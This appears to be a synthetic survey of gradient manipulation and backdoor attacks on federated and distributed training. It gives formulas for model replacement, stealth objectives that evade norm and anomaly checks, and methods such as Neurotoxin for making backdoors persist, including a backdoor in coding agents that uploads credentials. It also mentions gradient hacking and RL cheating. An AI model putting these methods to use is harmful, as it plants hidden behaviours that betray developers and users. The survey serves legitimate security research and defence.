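# Gradient manipulation during training: planting behaviours in a model and defending against it

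## Gradients, updates and the people who can alter them

A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. A computer runs the model on some examples, measures how wrong the answers are, works out which small change to each parameter would make them less wrong, and applies those changes. It repeats this process, often many thousands of times. Gradient manipulation means interfering with these changes before they reach the model. An attacker who can do this may ruin the model or plant a behaviour in it without altering any training examples.

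Most research concerns federated learning, in which many phones, hospitals or companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data. The problem also arises when large models are trained across many machines that exchange updates. Defenders cap the size of each update (clipping), combine updates using a rule that is harder to skew than an average (robust aggregation), or look for updates that seem out of place. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, that motivated attackers can get past robust aggregation, and that clipping helps only to some extent and usually reduces accuracy.

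### One training step in numbers

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on some data. The gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Moving the parameters against the gradient therefore lowers the loss, provided the step is small enough. This is gradient descent:

new w = w − η × g

Here w stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

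A model with a single parameter w might predict y as wx, with the squared error as its loss. If w is 1 and a training example has x = 2 and the correct answer y = 6, the model predicts 2, so the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The gradient is 2(wx − y)x, or 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the step raises w by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss on this example drops to 5.76.

Training normally averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step. If we add a second example with x = 1 and y = 3, its gradient at w = 1 is −4. Averaging this with the first example's gradient of −16 gives −10, so w moves to 1.5 and the average loss falls from 10 to about 5.6. Both examples fit the rule y = 3x, so further steps will move w towards 3.

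Now suppose two machines compute one gradient each, and the second reports +20 instead of −4. The average becomes +2, and w falls to 0.9, away from the right answer. The machine that averages the gradients receives −16 and +20. If it does not hold the examples, it has no direct way to check which number is false. Even the correct gradients, −16 and −4, differ by a factor of four, although both examples follow the same rule.

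### A round of federated learning

Sending a gradient after every step is slow over an ordinary network, so participants (the devices, machines or organisations that contribute to the shared model) usually take several steps on their own first. Two steps on the first example above move w from 1 to 1.8 and then to 2.28. The participant reports the old value minus the new one, 1 − 2.28 = −1.28, which is called a pseudo-gradient because the server treats it as if it were a gradient. An "update" is anything a participant sends to change the shared model, whether a plain gradient or the result of local training.

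A round begins when the server picks some of the participants and sends them the current parameters. Each one trains on its own data and returns an update. The server then applies its aggregation rule, the function that turns many updates into one, changes the shared model accordingly and starts the next round. The usual rule is an average that gives more weight to participants with more data. It matches the overall goal of the training, which Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, write as

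f(w) = Σ pₖ fₖ(w)

where fₖ is the loss on participant k's data and the weights pₖ add up to 1.

This arrangement keeps the data private, but it also prevents the server from recomputing an update to check it. A plain average does not limit the size of an update, so one oversized update can outweigh all the rest. Honest updates also differ from one another because participants hold different data, which is called heterogeneity. A hospital that treats mostly children will send different updates from one that treats mostly the elderly. Dang and colleagues point out that many robust rules assume honest updates lie close together, and that when the data differ a lot, honest updates already look like outliers.

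### Where someone can alter a correction

| Point of access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| A participant | Its own data, and the shared model in each round it joins; as a rule, not the other updates | Its own update, which can be any vector of the right length |
| The server | Every version of the model, and every update unless participants encrypt them | The aggregation rule, the choice of participants, and the model that everyone receives |
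| A machine holding some of the layers | Its own parameters, the intermediate results from earlier layers, and the gradients that come back from later ones | Its own parameters, and whatever it passes forward or back |
| The training code | Perhaps nothing while writing it; once it runs, whatever the code can reach and send out | The calculation itself, on every machine that runs the code |
| An insider | Whatever their account opens, which may include code, data, models and logs | Any of the above, within the limits of their permissions |

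A malicious participant receives the model's actual parameters, so it can test an update on its own copy before sending it, but it does not know the other participants' data. One person can also pose as many participants (a Sybil attack), so a defence must consider the number of malicious identities. Dang and colleagues also identify gateways as a weak point. These machines collect updates from many small devices and pass them on, so whoever takes over a gateway can send updates on behalf of all the devices behind it.

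The third row of the table describes pipeline parallelism, which splits a model's layers among machines that pass intermediate results to each other. Averaging gives no protection here unless several machines hold copies of the same layers. A false gradient sent back by one machine also corrupts the gradients of all earlier layers, because each layer's gradient depends on the one passed back to it.

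An attacker who controls the code has the most reach. Vassilev and colleagues list source code control as a separate capability, and give an altered random number generator and altered third-party libraries as examples. They consider such attacks hard to rule out, partly because the randomness built into training makes it difficult to verify that a program did what it should. Insiders don't need to break in; in 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with its training runs.

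### What the attacker wants

An availability attack is meant to make the whole model useless or to stall its training. This is the crudest goal and the easiest to notice, since accuracy drops for everyone. In federated learning, such an attack usually requires control of a large percentage of the participants, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

Other attackers want the model to keep working normally except on certain inputs. A targeted error makes the model get a few chosen inputs wrong, such as one person's face, and nobody has to alter those inputs when the model is in use. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, called the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture or an odd phrase in a text. Someone usually has to add the trigger, but it can work on almost any input.

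Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. This rate means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because even a backdoor that works every time will probably fail the developer's routine tests if it visibly damages the model. A backdoor that doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy can pass all of them.

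### Byzantine participants

Much of the theory makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that f of the n participants are malicious, can send any message at all, and may collude. These participants are called Byzantine, a term that comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). *The Byzantine Generals Problem* is about computer reliability, specifically broken components that send conflicting information to different parts of a system. It describes the problem through a story about generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors.

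In the Byzantine generals problem, the loyal generals must all settle on the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to push them into a bad one. The best-known result, from Lamport and colleagues, is that if senders can falsify messages freely, agreement is possible only when more than two thirds of the generals are loyal. With three generals, one of them a traitor, agreement can fail. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant tells him the order was "retreat". He cannot tell whether the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Since he must obey a loyal commander, he has to attack in either case. By the same reasoning, the other lieutenant, if loyal, must retreat when the commander tells him to, so a treacherous commander can split them by giving them different orders. Signatures that nobody can forge remove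 the two-thirds limit.

Ordinary federated learning mostly avoids this problem, because one trusted server receives each update once and sends everybody the same model. The danger of a bad plan remains. Lamport and colleagues did not formally define "bad". They suggested combining opinions by a robust method, such as a majority vote, and argued that a few traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is bad. This argument does not carry over to updates with millions of entries, because honest updates can lie far apart and an attacker may find a harmful direction between them. Much of the work on robust aggregation is about specifying precisely how far the result may stray from the average of the honest updates.

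### Neighbouring ideas

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, and the machines then correctly compute gradients from the altered data. In the numerical example, an attacker could produce the same false gradient of +20 by relabelling the second example from 3 to −9, since 2 × (1 + 9) × 1 = 20. In a model that small, an attacker can produce any gradient by choosing the right label. In a large model, realistic examples can produce only some of the possible gradient vectors. A gradient attack can also use the others, but how much this extra freedom helps in practice is disputed.

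Someone who edits the weights of a finished model has no honest updates to compete with, and the edit has to survive further training only if the recipient trains the model again. An attacker who works through gradients usually faces both problems.

Gradients can also leak private data to an attacker who reads the updates without changing them. If the small model has a constant term b, starting at zero, it predicts wx + b. On the first example the gradient is −16 for w and −8 for b. Dividing the first by the second gives 2, which is x. Half of −8 is the error, −4, so anyone who knows the model can work out that y was 6. The same principle applies to large models and large batches, though they make reconstruction much harder.

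Writers on AI alignment use "gradient hacking" to mean the possibility that a model shapes its own updates through its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, the updates depend on what the model tried. If a model consistently avoided some action, training would have little evidence from which to encourage or discourage that action. This differs from gradient manipulation because no outsider is involved and the training code computes every gradient correctly.

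Developers also steer gradients to protect models. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to flag attempts as cheating and confined the updates from those attempts to a separate set of parameters. They then removed that set, and cheating by an eight-billion-parameter model fell almost to zero.

### "Model poisoning" in NIST's taxonomy and in EU law

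Official documents mostly classify gradient attacks as "model poisoning", a term with no settled meaning. Vassilev and colleagues define it as poisoning that works through control of the model's parameters, and explicitly include malicious local updates in federated learning. They also apply the term to ready-made models that already contain a backdoor, and to an attack that tampers with the randomness of training. Their usage therefore covers both gradient attacks and edits to finished weights.

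The EU's AI Act defines poisoning more narrowly. Its cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, require measures, where appropriate, against poisoning and several other attacks. The article defines data poisoning as tampering with the examples a model learns from, and model poisoning as tampering with "pre-trained components used in training". Read literally, neither definition covers a false update that a hospital sends during federated training. The article also contains a broader duty to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, which could cover an outsider who hijacks a participant. This duty fits less well when the attacker is an enrolled participant or an employee, since both have permission to take part. A draft European standard repeats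 the Act's definition, as iTeh Standards' entry for *prEN 18282* shows, so the narrow sense may well be used in compliance work.

None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Article 15 alone but postponed its application. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Omnibus also added to the AI Act a rule already in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, under which a high-risk system covered by both acts counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act.

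## How one participant can take over a plain average

In the two-machine example, one false gradient of +20 pushed the parameter the wrong way. An attacker among ten or a thousand participants can do the same with a larger false gradient. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found plain averaging, which is one such rule, on all 14 federated learning platforms they compared. Eleven list no defence against malicious updates, although most of those offer differential privacy, which normally caps the length of each update.

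### The lemma of Blanchard and colleagues

In each round, a server receives one vector from each of n participants, V₁ to Vₙ. The first premise is that the server combines them linearly, multiplying each vector by a fixed weight and adding the results.

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

In a plain average all the weights are 1/n. If the server gives more weight to participants with more data, the weights differ but the rule is still linear.

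The proof needs three more premises. Every participant has a nonzero weight and therefore some influence. The server accepts any vector with the right number of entries, whatever its magnitude. The attacker, participant n, knows its own weight and the weighted sum of the other vectors. Blanchard and colleagues assume that malicious participants know everything, including the aggregation rule and each honest vector, but their proof uses only the sum.

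Now let U be any vector that the attacker would like the server to use. The attacker sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The server multiplies this by λₙ, which gives U minus all the honest contributions. It then adds the honest contributions back, which leaves exactly U. An attacker who repeats this in every round chooses every training step and can keep the model from converging.

Giving the attacker a smaller weight doesn't help, because the attacker can divide by that weight and send a longer vector. A weight of zero would help, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to know which participant is malicious. The remaining options are nonlinear rules, such as Krum, which they propose, or a limit on what the server accepts.

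The lemma holds whether or not the participant is malicious. Blanchard and colleagues also had faulty machines in mind. A broken machine won't hit a chosen target, but one extremely long vector from it still ruins the step.

### An example with ten participants

Suppose nine honest participants send updates for a single parameter, ranging from 0.06 to 0.14 in steps of 0.01. The updates add up to 0.90, so their average is 0.10. A tenth participant wants the average of all ten to be 1.0. The ten updates must then add up to 10, so it sends 10 − 0.90 = 9.1. To reverse the step and make the average −1.0, it would send −10.9. A real model has millions of parameters, and the attacker does the same subtraction for each one.

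With more honest participants, the attacker has to send a larger number, but it can still set the average. To bring the average to 1 against 99 honest participants whose updates average 0.10, it has to send 100 − 9.9 = 90.1. In the group of ten, it would also have to send 90.1 if the server gave it a weight of only 0.01 and each honest participant a weight of 0.11.

In practice the attacker probably won't know the 0.90. It would have to see the other nine updates before sending its own, and Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because an attacker who waits for the slowest participant may miss the deadline. A guess does nearly as well, though:

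| What the attacker assumes about the other nine | What it sends | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The true sum, 0.90 | 9.1 | 1.00 |
| Last round's sum, say 0.80 | 9.2 | 1.01 |
| A sum of zero | 10.0 | 1.09 |

An attacker who took part in the last round can easily work out the sum of the honest updates from that round. It has the model from before and after, so it can calculate the total change and subtract its own share. Even guessing that the honest updates sum to zero misses the target by only 0.09, because they are so small next to the malicious update. An attacker without an exact target doesn't need to guess.

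### Model replacement

An attacker who can choose the average still has to decide what it should be. For a backdoor, nobody can tell from the trigger which of several million numbers to change, or by how much. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) used ordinary training to find these changes, and called their method model replacement.

The attacker receives the shared model G like every other participant. It trains its copy simultaneously on ordinary examples with correct labels and triggered examples with the labels it wants. This produces a model X that performs the normal task and also contains the backdoor. The attacker then tries to make the next shared model equal to X.

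If it sent the plain difference X − G, averaging would shrink that difference to a small fraction, and honest training would soon erase the rest. So it enlarges the difference first. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write an update as the new model minus the old one, which means that the server adds updates instead of subtracting them:

new G = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)]

Here L₁ to Lₘ are the models of the m participants in this round, n is the number of participants in the whole system, and η is the server's own learning rate. The attacker sets the left side to X and solves for its own update. Near the end of training the honest differences roughly cancel one another, so it leaves them out and gets

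malicious update ≈ (n/η) × (X − G)

The server multiplies the attacker's update by η/n and adds it to G, which gives X apart from the contribution of the honest updates. The attacker's update is the vector from the lemma with the honest sum set to zero, as in the bottom row of the table. If the server takes a plain average of the m models, η equals n/m and the scaling factor is m. With ten participants in a round, the attacker multiplies X − G by ten.

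Honest updates cancel each other out more as training goes on. Early on, every participant's model is still learning the same common patterns, so honest updates point the same way and add up to a large change. Later, they mostly reflect the quirks of each participant's data. They also get shorter. *SparseFed* (2021) points out that if the learning rate declines over time, as it typically does, most honest updates end up with a length close to zero.

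Test conditions can exaggerate this advantage. In the published test of A3FL, a backdoor attack that also optimises its trigger, the honest participants' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame kept the rate constant in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025), the backdoor's average success after the attack fell by about 42%, although the model's ordinary accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%.

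An attacker who doesn't know n or η can raise the scaling factor from round to round and check each new shared model for the backdoor. A factor that is too small still moves the shared model towards X. For example, half the right factor moves it halfway from G to X. If the server picks two malicious participants for the same round, they split the update between them, because two full-size updates would overshoot X.

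### What a single malicious round achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this in 2018 on two models that were small even then. One sorted pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They divided 50,000 training pictures unevenly among 100 participants, and the server picked ten participants at random for each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. The trigger for this kind of backdoor is part of the scene, so nobody has to edit a picture to set it off.

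The other model predicted the next word in posts by 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The scaling factor was 100 in both experiments.

In the main test, one malicious participant took part in one round. The attack success rate rose to almost 100% immediately afterwards and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the normal task did not suffer. An attacker who altered its training data but sent the update without scaling it could not plant the backdoor in one round. The image result comes from a narrow test, because the attacker trained on nearly all the CIFAR-10 images that had the chosen feature, and the researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the three images they had held back.

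They also ran a longer test in which the attacker controlled a fixed share of the participants and attacked whenever the server picked one of them. Eight malicious Reddit users, about 0.01% of the total, were enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. On average, the server would pick one of the eight only about once in those 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more participants to reach a similar success rate, though it isn't clear how many. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give 400 in their introduction, but 2.5% of all participants, or about 2,000, in their results.

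An attack that needs only one round has an advantage over one that needs several. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier attack papers for assuming that the attacker can take part in many rounds in a row. If the server picks a tenth of the participants at random each round, a given participant has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked for five particular rounds in a row, but a more than 99% chance of being picked at least once in 50 rounds.

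Plain averaging is still vulnerable to this attack. In *Resilient Federated Chain*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026) used model replacement against plain averaging with 75 participants per round. The trigger was a white box in the corner of the picture. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, backdoor accuracy was 91% at the end of training, but it was still 69% to 76% under various defences. The loss on triggered pictures shows the difference more clearly. It was 0.29 under plain averaging and at least 2.5 under every defence.

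García-Márquez and colleagues also had the attacker try to wreck the model by training on wrong labels instead of a trigger. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. So an attacker may need very few participants if the server puts no limit on their updates, although the NIST taxonomy associates availability attacks with control of many.

### Training for stealth and effect at once

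In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) made the attack harder in one respect by giving all participants similar data, so that an odd update would stand out. One of the ten participants was malicious, and all ten took part in every round. The attacker's goal was a targeted error in which the model would mistake one particular picture of a sandal for a sneaker.

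In the simplest version, the attacker trained only on that picture and multiplied its update by ten. After three rounds, the shared model was highly confident in the wrong answer, but it still became accurate on other pictures. A server could have caught the attacker by adding each update separately to the current model and testing the result on ordinary pictures. With the malicious update added, the model's accuracy never came within 10% of the shared model's.

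Bhagoji and colleagues therefore had the attacker minimise three quantities together:

a × (loss on the targeted picture) + (loss on ordinary data) + b × (distance from last round's average honest update)

The numbers a and b set the balance. The second term keeps the update useful for the normal task, and the third keeps it near what honest participants send. The attacker needs to enlarge only the part of the update that comes from the targeted picture, whereas model replacement enlarges the whole update. With this objective, the malicious update passed the accuracy test in 10 of 15 rounds. It did better still when the attacker alternated between the goals, taking a few steps towards the wrong answer, enlarging the result, and then taking more steps to make the update look normal again. The update's accuracy was then close to the shared model's, and its distances from the honest updates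 overlapped with the distances between honest updates.

They also tested an attack close to the recipe in the lemma, in which the attacker estimated the others' combined update from earlier rounds and subtracted it from its own. Subtracting it made the attack less successful and disturbed the training, perhaps because cancelling the honest updates also cancels whatever the model would have learned from them. The attack worked much better when the attacker started the malicious training from where the others would probably move the model. In the third round, the shared model's confidence in the wrong answer was 0.89, compared with 0.34 under the alternating attack.

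Bagdasaryan and colleagues built stealth into model replacement in a similar way, with the objective

α × L(class) + (1 − α) × L(anomaly)

L(class) is the loss on ordinary and triggered examples together. L(anomaly) measures how unusual the attacker's model would look to the server, for instance by its distance from the current shared model. The weight α sets how much each term counts. To define L(anomaly), the attacker has to know or guess what the server checks.

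The two groups disagree about whose attack is more practical. Bhagoji and colleagues object that replacing the whole model doesn't work before training has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues answer that Bhagoji's attack needs the attacker in every round and changes the model's answer for only one picture. Each group's experiments partly support the other's objection. Backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted very early tended to fade quickly. When Bhagoji and colleagues let the server pick ten of 100 participants at random, the wrong answer disappeared after some rounds that didn't include the attacker.

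### Why ordinary accuracy barely moves

The attacker starts from the current shared model and keeps training it on the normal task, so X is usually about as good at that task as G. The backdoor affects very few inputs. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars among its 60,000 pictures, so a model that misclassified all of them would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on the whole dataset.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that large networks also have spare capacity. They planted ten phrases in the word predictor in a single round. Each worked at least 90% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

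This depends on the attacker having enough ordinary data. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a pixel pattern that can appear on any picture as the trigger, the attacker needed 20,000 normal pictures. With fewer, its model classified almost every picture as a bird. Bhagoji and colleagues had a similar problem with census records. Their simple attack lowered accuracy from 84.8% to about 80%, while the alternating version kept it at 84%.

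Repeated attacks can do more damage. In experiments by García-Márquez and colleagues, the backdoor lowered plain averaging's accuracy by about three percentage points on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 97% to 84% and averaged only 69% over the last ten rounds. One likely reason is that each attack replaces a model trained on everyone's data with one that a single participant has just adjusted to its own. Chen and colleagues also found that scaling can noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy, and concluded that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should avoid it.

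### The length of the update

Scaling up a malicious update so that its backdoor survives averaging also makes the update easier to detect. In the ten-participant example, the malicious update of 9.1 is 65 times the largest honest one. A server that ignored every update above 0.2 would keep all nine honest updates and stop the attack. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) proposes a threshold of this kind, and *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) treats a limit on update length as a necessary defence against model replacement.

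Attackers can shorten the malicious update by choosing an easier backdoor. In the word predictor, changing the phrase from "pasta from Astoria is" to the rarer "pasta from Astoria tastes" halved the update's length from 53.3 to 26.7. Attackers can also use a smaller scaling factor, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues found was often good enough. Not scaling at all is riskier. When Chen and colleagues tested the attack without scaling, the backdoor had little success on two sets of tabular records, though they had also made the conditions harder with random selection and uneven data.

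A server can reject long updates only if it can measure them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected that servers often couldn't, because secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, reveals the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. However, more than half of the industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues examined don't use secure aggregation.

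## Why some planted behaviours survive further training

The backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in a single round worked almost every time at first and then faded. Training usually continues after an attack, so the model people eventually use may no longer contain the backdoor. An attacker who stays can keep replanting it, but planting one that lasts after the attacker leaves is harder.

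Durability is the number of further honest rounds during which the attack success rate stays above a stated level. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, usually set the level at 50% and call this number the backdoor's lifespan. Success rates fluctuate, so the exact definition matters. If the rate over five rounds is 90%, 70%, 45%, 55% and 40%, it first falls below 50% in round 3, but the last round above 50% is round 4. The paper's written definition uses the first drop below the level, while its formula uses the last round above it.

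### How honest updates erase a backdoor

Honest participants can erase a backdoor without knowing that it exists. Let the backdoor loss be the model's loss on triggered inputs, with the attacker's chosen answers counted as correct. One small honest training step changes it roughly as follows:

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (b · h)

Here b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, h is the honest gradient, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this approximation to explain why some backdoors outlast others. Honest training weakens the backdoor when b · h is negative and strengthens it when b · h is positive.

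In a two-parameter model, let the backdoor gradient be b = (−2, −1), the honest gradient h = (3, 0) and the learning rate η = 0.1. The dot product b · h is −6, so one honest step raises the backdoor loss by about 0.6. If the backdoor depended only on the second parameter, b would be (0, −1), the dot product would be zero and the honest step would leave the backdoor unchanged. The approximation applies to one small step, and both gradients change during training.

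Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, examined how honest participants' data affects how long a backdoor lasts. Their attacker used model replacement to make an image classifier label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. Dai and Li found that removing the other cars from the honest participants' data made the backdoor last much longer, removing the birds made it fade sooner, and removing any other class made little difference. They argue that the model represents a car in front of a striped wall much like any other car, so training on ordinary cars restores the correct label, while training on birds reinforces the attacker's target class and slows the forgetting.

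Dai and Li used this finding to design an attack. The attacker first trains the model to represent the poisoned pictures less like cars and more like birds, then trains the part that assigns labels. Backdoors planted this way lasted 1.2 to 4 times as long as those from earlier attacks.

### Neurotoxin

Zhang and colleagues looked for parameters that honest training changes little. They relied on an earlier observation that a small number of coordinates (single entries of the update vector) account for most of the length of the combined honest gradient. Their attacker marks the few per cent of coordinates that changed most in the shared model during the previous round. It then trains on its poisoned data, setting the gradient to zero in the marked coordinates at every step. *PerDoor* (2022) similarly targets parameters that change little between rounds and contribute least to ordinary accuracy.

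In the main experiments, the server picked ten participants per round and capped the length of their updates. In every round of the attack, one of the ten was malicious. The lifespans below are measured in rounds, at the 50% level.

| Task and trigger | Rounds of attack | Ordinary backdoor | With Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit word prediction, people of certain nationalities | 40 | 11 | 67 |
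| Reddit word prediction, people of certain skin colours | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Reddit word prediction, roads in certain places | 40 | 18 | 54 |
| CIFAR-10, one class mislabelled as another | 250 | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100, one class mislabelled as another | 200 | 943 | 1,723 |

Avoiding too many coordinates shortens the backdoor's lifespan, because the attacker needs enough free coordinates to learn the backdoor. In an 80-round attack with the nationality trigger, the lifespan was 44 rounds with no coordinates masked, 197 with 5% masked and 6 with 45% masked.

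Two other results fit the explanation. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor loss was less sharply curved around the Neurotoxin model, so a given change in the parameters should raise it less. When the server added a little random noise to all coordinates, the Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan on the skin-colour trigger fell from 70 rounds to 41, while the ordinary backdoor's fell only from 17 to 13. The noise also disturbs the coordinates that honest gradients rarely move, which removes part of Neurotoxin's advantage.

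The method helped little on film reviews and GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, where ordinary backdoors already lasted. Zhang and colleagues concluded that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. However, they attacked GPT-2 from round 0 and the smaller word predictor from round 2,000, so size was not the only difference. Attackers still combine the masking with other components, as in the attack that Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested on face pictures in *Color Matters*.

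### Layers that carry the backdoor

Neurotoxin chooses coordinates by how much honest training moves them. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead looks for the layers that the backdoor needs. The attacker trains one clean copy of the shared model, then trains it further on poisoned data to get a malicious copy. The attacker replaces each layer of the malicious copy in turn with the clean version and records how far the attack success rate drops. The attacker then moves malicious layers into the clean copy, starting with the layer that caused the largest drop, until the backdoor works almost as well as in the malicious copy.

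In a five-layer network, a single layer was enough to carry the planted behaviour. Larger networks also had a small set of critical layers, generally among the deeper ones, which combine simple features such as edges into whole objects. The attacker can therefore send an update that is malicious only in those layers and close to the average of the honest updates everywhere else.

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether the choice of layers mattered by attacking the same number of non-critical layers. The server's defence, FLAME, which clusters updates and rejects outliers, accepted nearly all the malicious updates in both versions of the attack. In VGG19, an image classifier, the attack success rate was 84% with the critical layers and 3% with the non-critical ones. In ResNet18, a second classifier, the rates were 90% and 46%.

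This is evidence about where a backdoor sits, and only indirectly about durability, because about one malicious participant took part in every round. One result suggests that the location shifts during training. When the attacker identified the critical layers only in the first round and reused them, the success rate in ResNet18 was 37.9%, compared with about 95% when it repeated the search every round. An attacker who wants durability may face a conflict, because the layers critical to the backdoor may also be ones that honest training changes a great deal. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same layer swaps.

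### Triggers divided among participants

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the trigger among several malicious participants. For example, if the trigger is a pattern of four small bars, each of four participants trains on pictures that contain only one of the bars. When the model is in use, the attacker shows it all four bars together. The complete pattern worked better than any single bar, although no participant had trained on it.

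On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the divided backdoor still had an 89% success rate after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for an undivided one. Both attacks altered about the same number of pixels, but the four participants injected the divided backdoor through scaled-up updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, whereas the single attacker sent one such update in round 18. The extra injections, rather than the division, may therefore explain the difference.

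Later results are less favourable to divided triggers. Zhuang and colleagues compared divided and undivided triggers on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, with uneven data. The divided trigger averaged 26% success in VGG19 and 11% in ResNet18, while the undivided one averaged 75% and 71%. *Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) describes this as diluted attack strength, which attackers must offset with more poisoned examples. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that in decentralised training, where no central server combines the updates, success also depends on the attackers' positions in the network.

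Xie and colleagues' tests on loan records support the shared-parameter explanation more directly. After 20 rounds, a trigger made of features that mattered little for ordinary predictions still worked 86% of the time, while one made of important features had stopped working completely.

### One injection or many

A gradual attack can use smaller updates than a single injection, but honest participants' updates erase part of the backdoor between malicious updates. Whether a gradually planted backdoor lasts longer depends on which factors the comparison holds constant.

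The best evidence that longer attacks make backdoors last longer comes from Zhang and colleagues. When they extended the attack from 40 rounds to 100, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan rose from 11 rounds to 55 for the nationality trigger and from 17 to 108 for the skin-colour trigger. But the longer attack also contained two and a half times as many malicious updates. In another test, the attacker took part only in every second round, apparently sending 40 updates over 80 rounds instead of 40 in a row. Lifespans fell from 17 rounds to 11 for the ordinary backdoor and from 70 to 51 for Neurotoxin.

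Xie and colleagues varied the gap between their four injections. Sending all four in the same round failed because the scaled updates together wrecked the model. On two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, gaps from 1 to 50 rounds gave similar results. On the digits and the loan records, one gap worked best, and with longer gaps the effect of the early injections could wear off before the last one arrived. The evidence supports sending more malicious updates, but gives little reason to spread a fixed number over a longer time.

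### Durability in language models

Recent measurements in language models mostly concern a different attacker, who plants a backdoor in a model before releasing it for others to train further. No honest updates counteract the backdoor while this attacker is planting it, but the later training can erase it in the same way that honest updates can.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tried to make further training reinforce the backdoor. They searched for trigger words that made the backdoor's gradient point in a similar direction to the gradient of an ordinary task, judging whether a film review was positive. They then trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on clean reviews, followed by code and mathematics with some reviews mixed in. The backdoor still worked on 99% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger. In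 the one-billion-parameter model, the success rate of a backdoor triggered by rare words fell from 87% to 2%.

When Cui and colleagues left reviews out of the later code and mathematics stage for the largest model, the aligned backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell too. Users who try to preserve an old skill may therefore also preserve a backdoor aligned with it.

Zhan and colleagues tested larger models that write and repair software. A comment in the code triggered the planted behaviour, a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker. All the backdoors worked every time at first. The models then went through 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on examples of good work and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The strengthened version in the table received extra training before release to lower the backdoor loss and align the backdoor with ordinary training.

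| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

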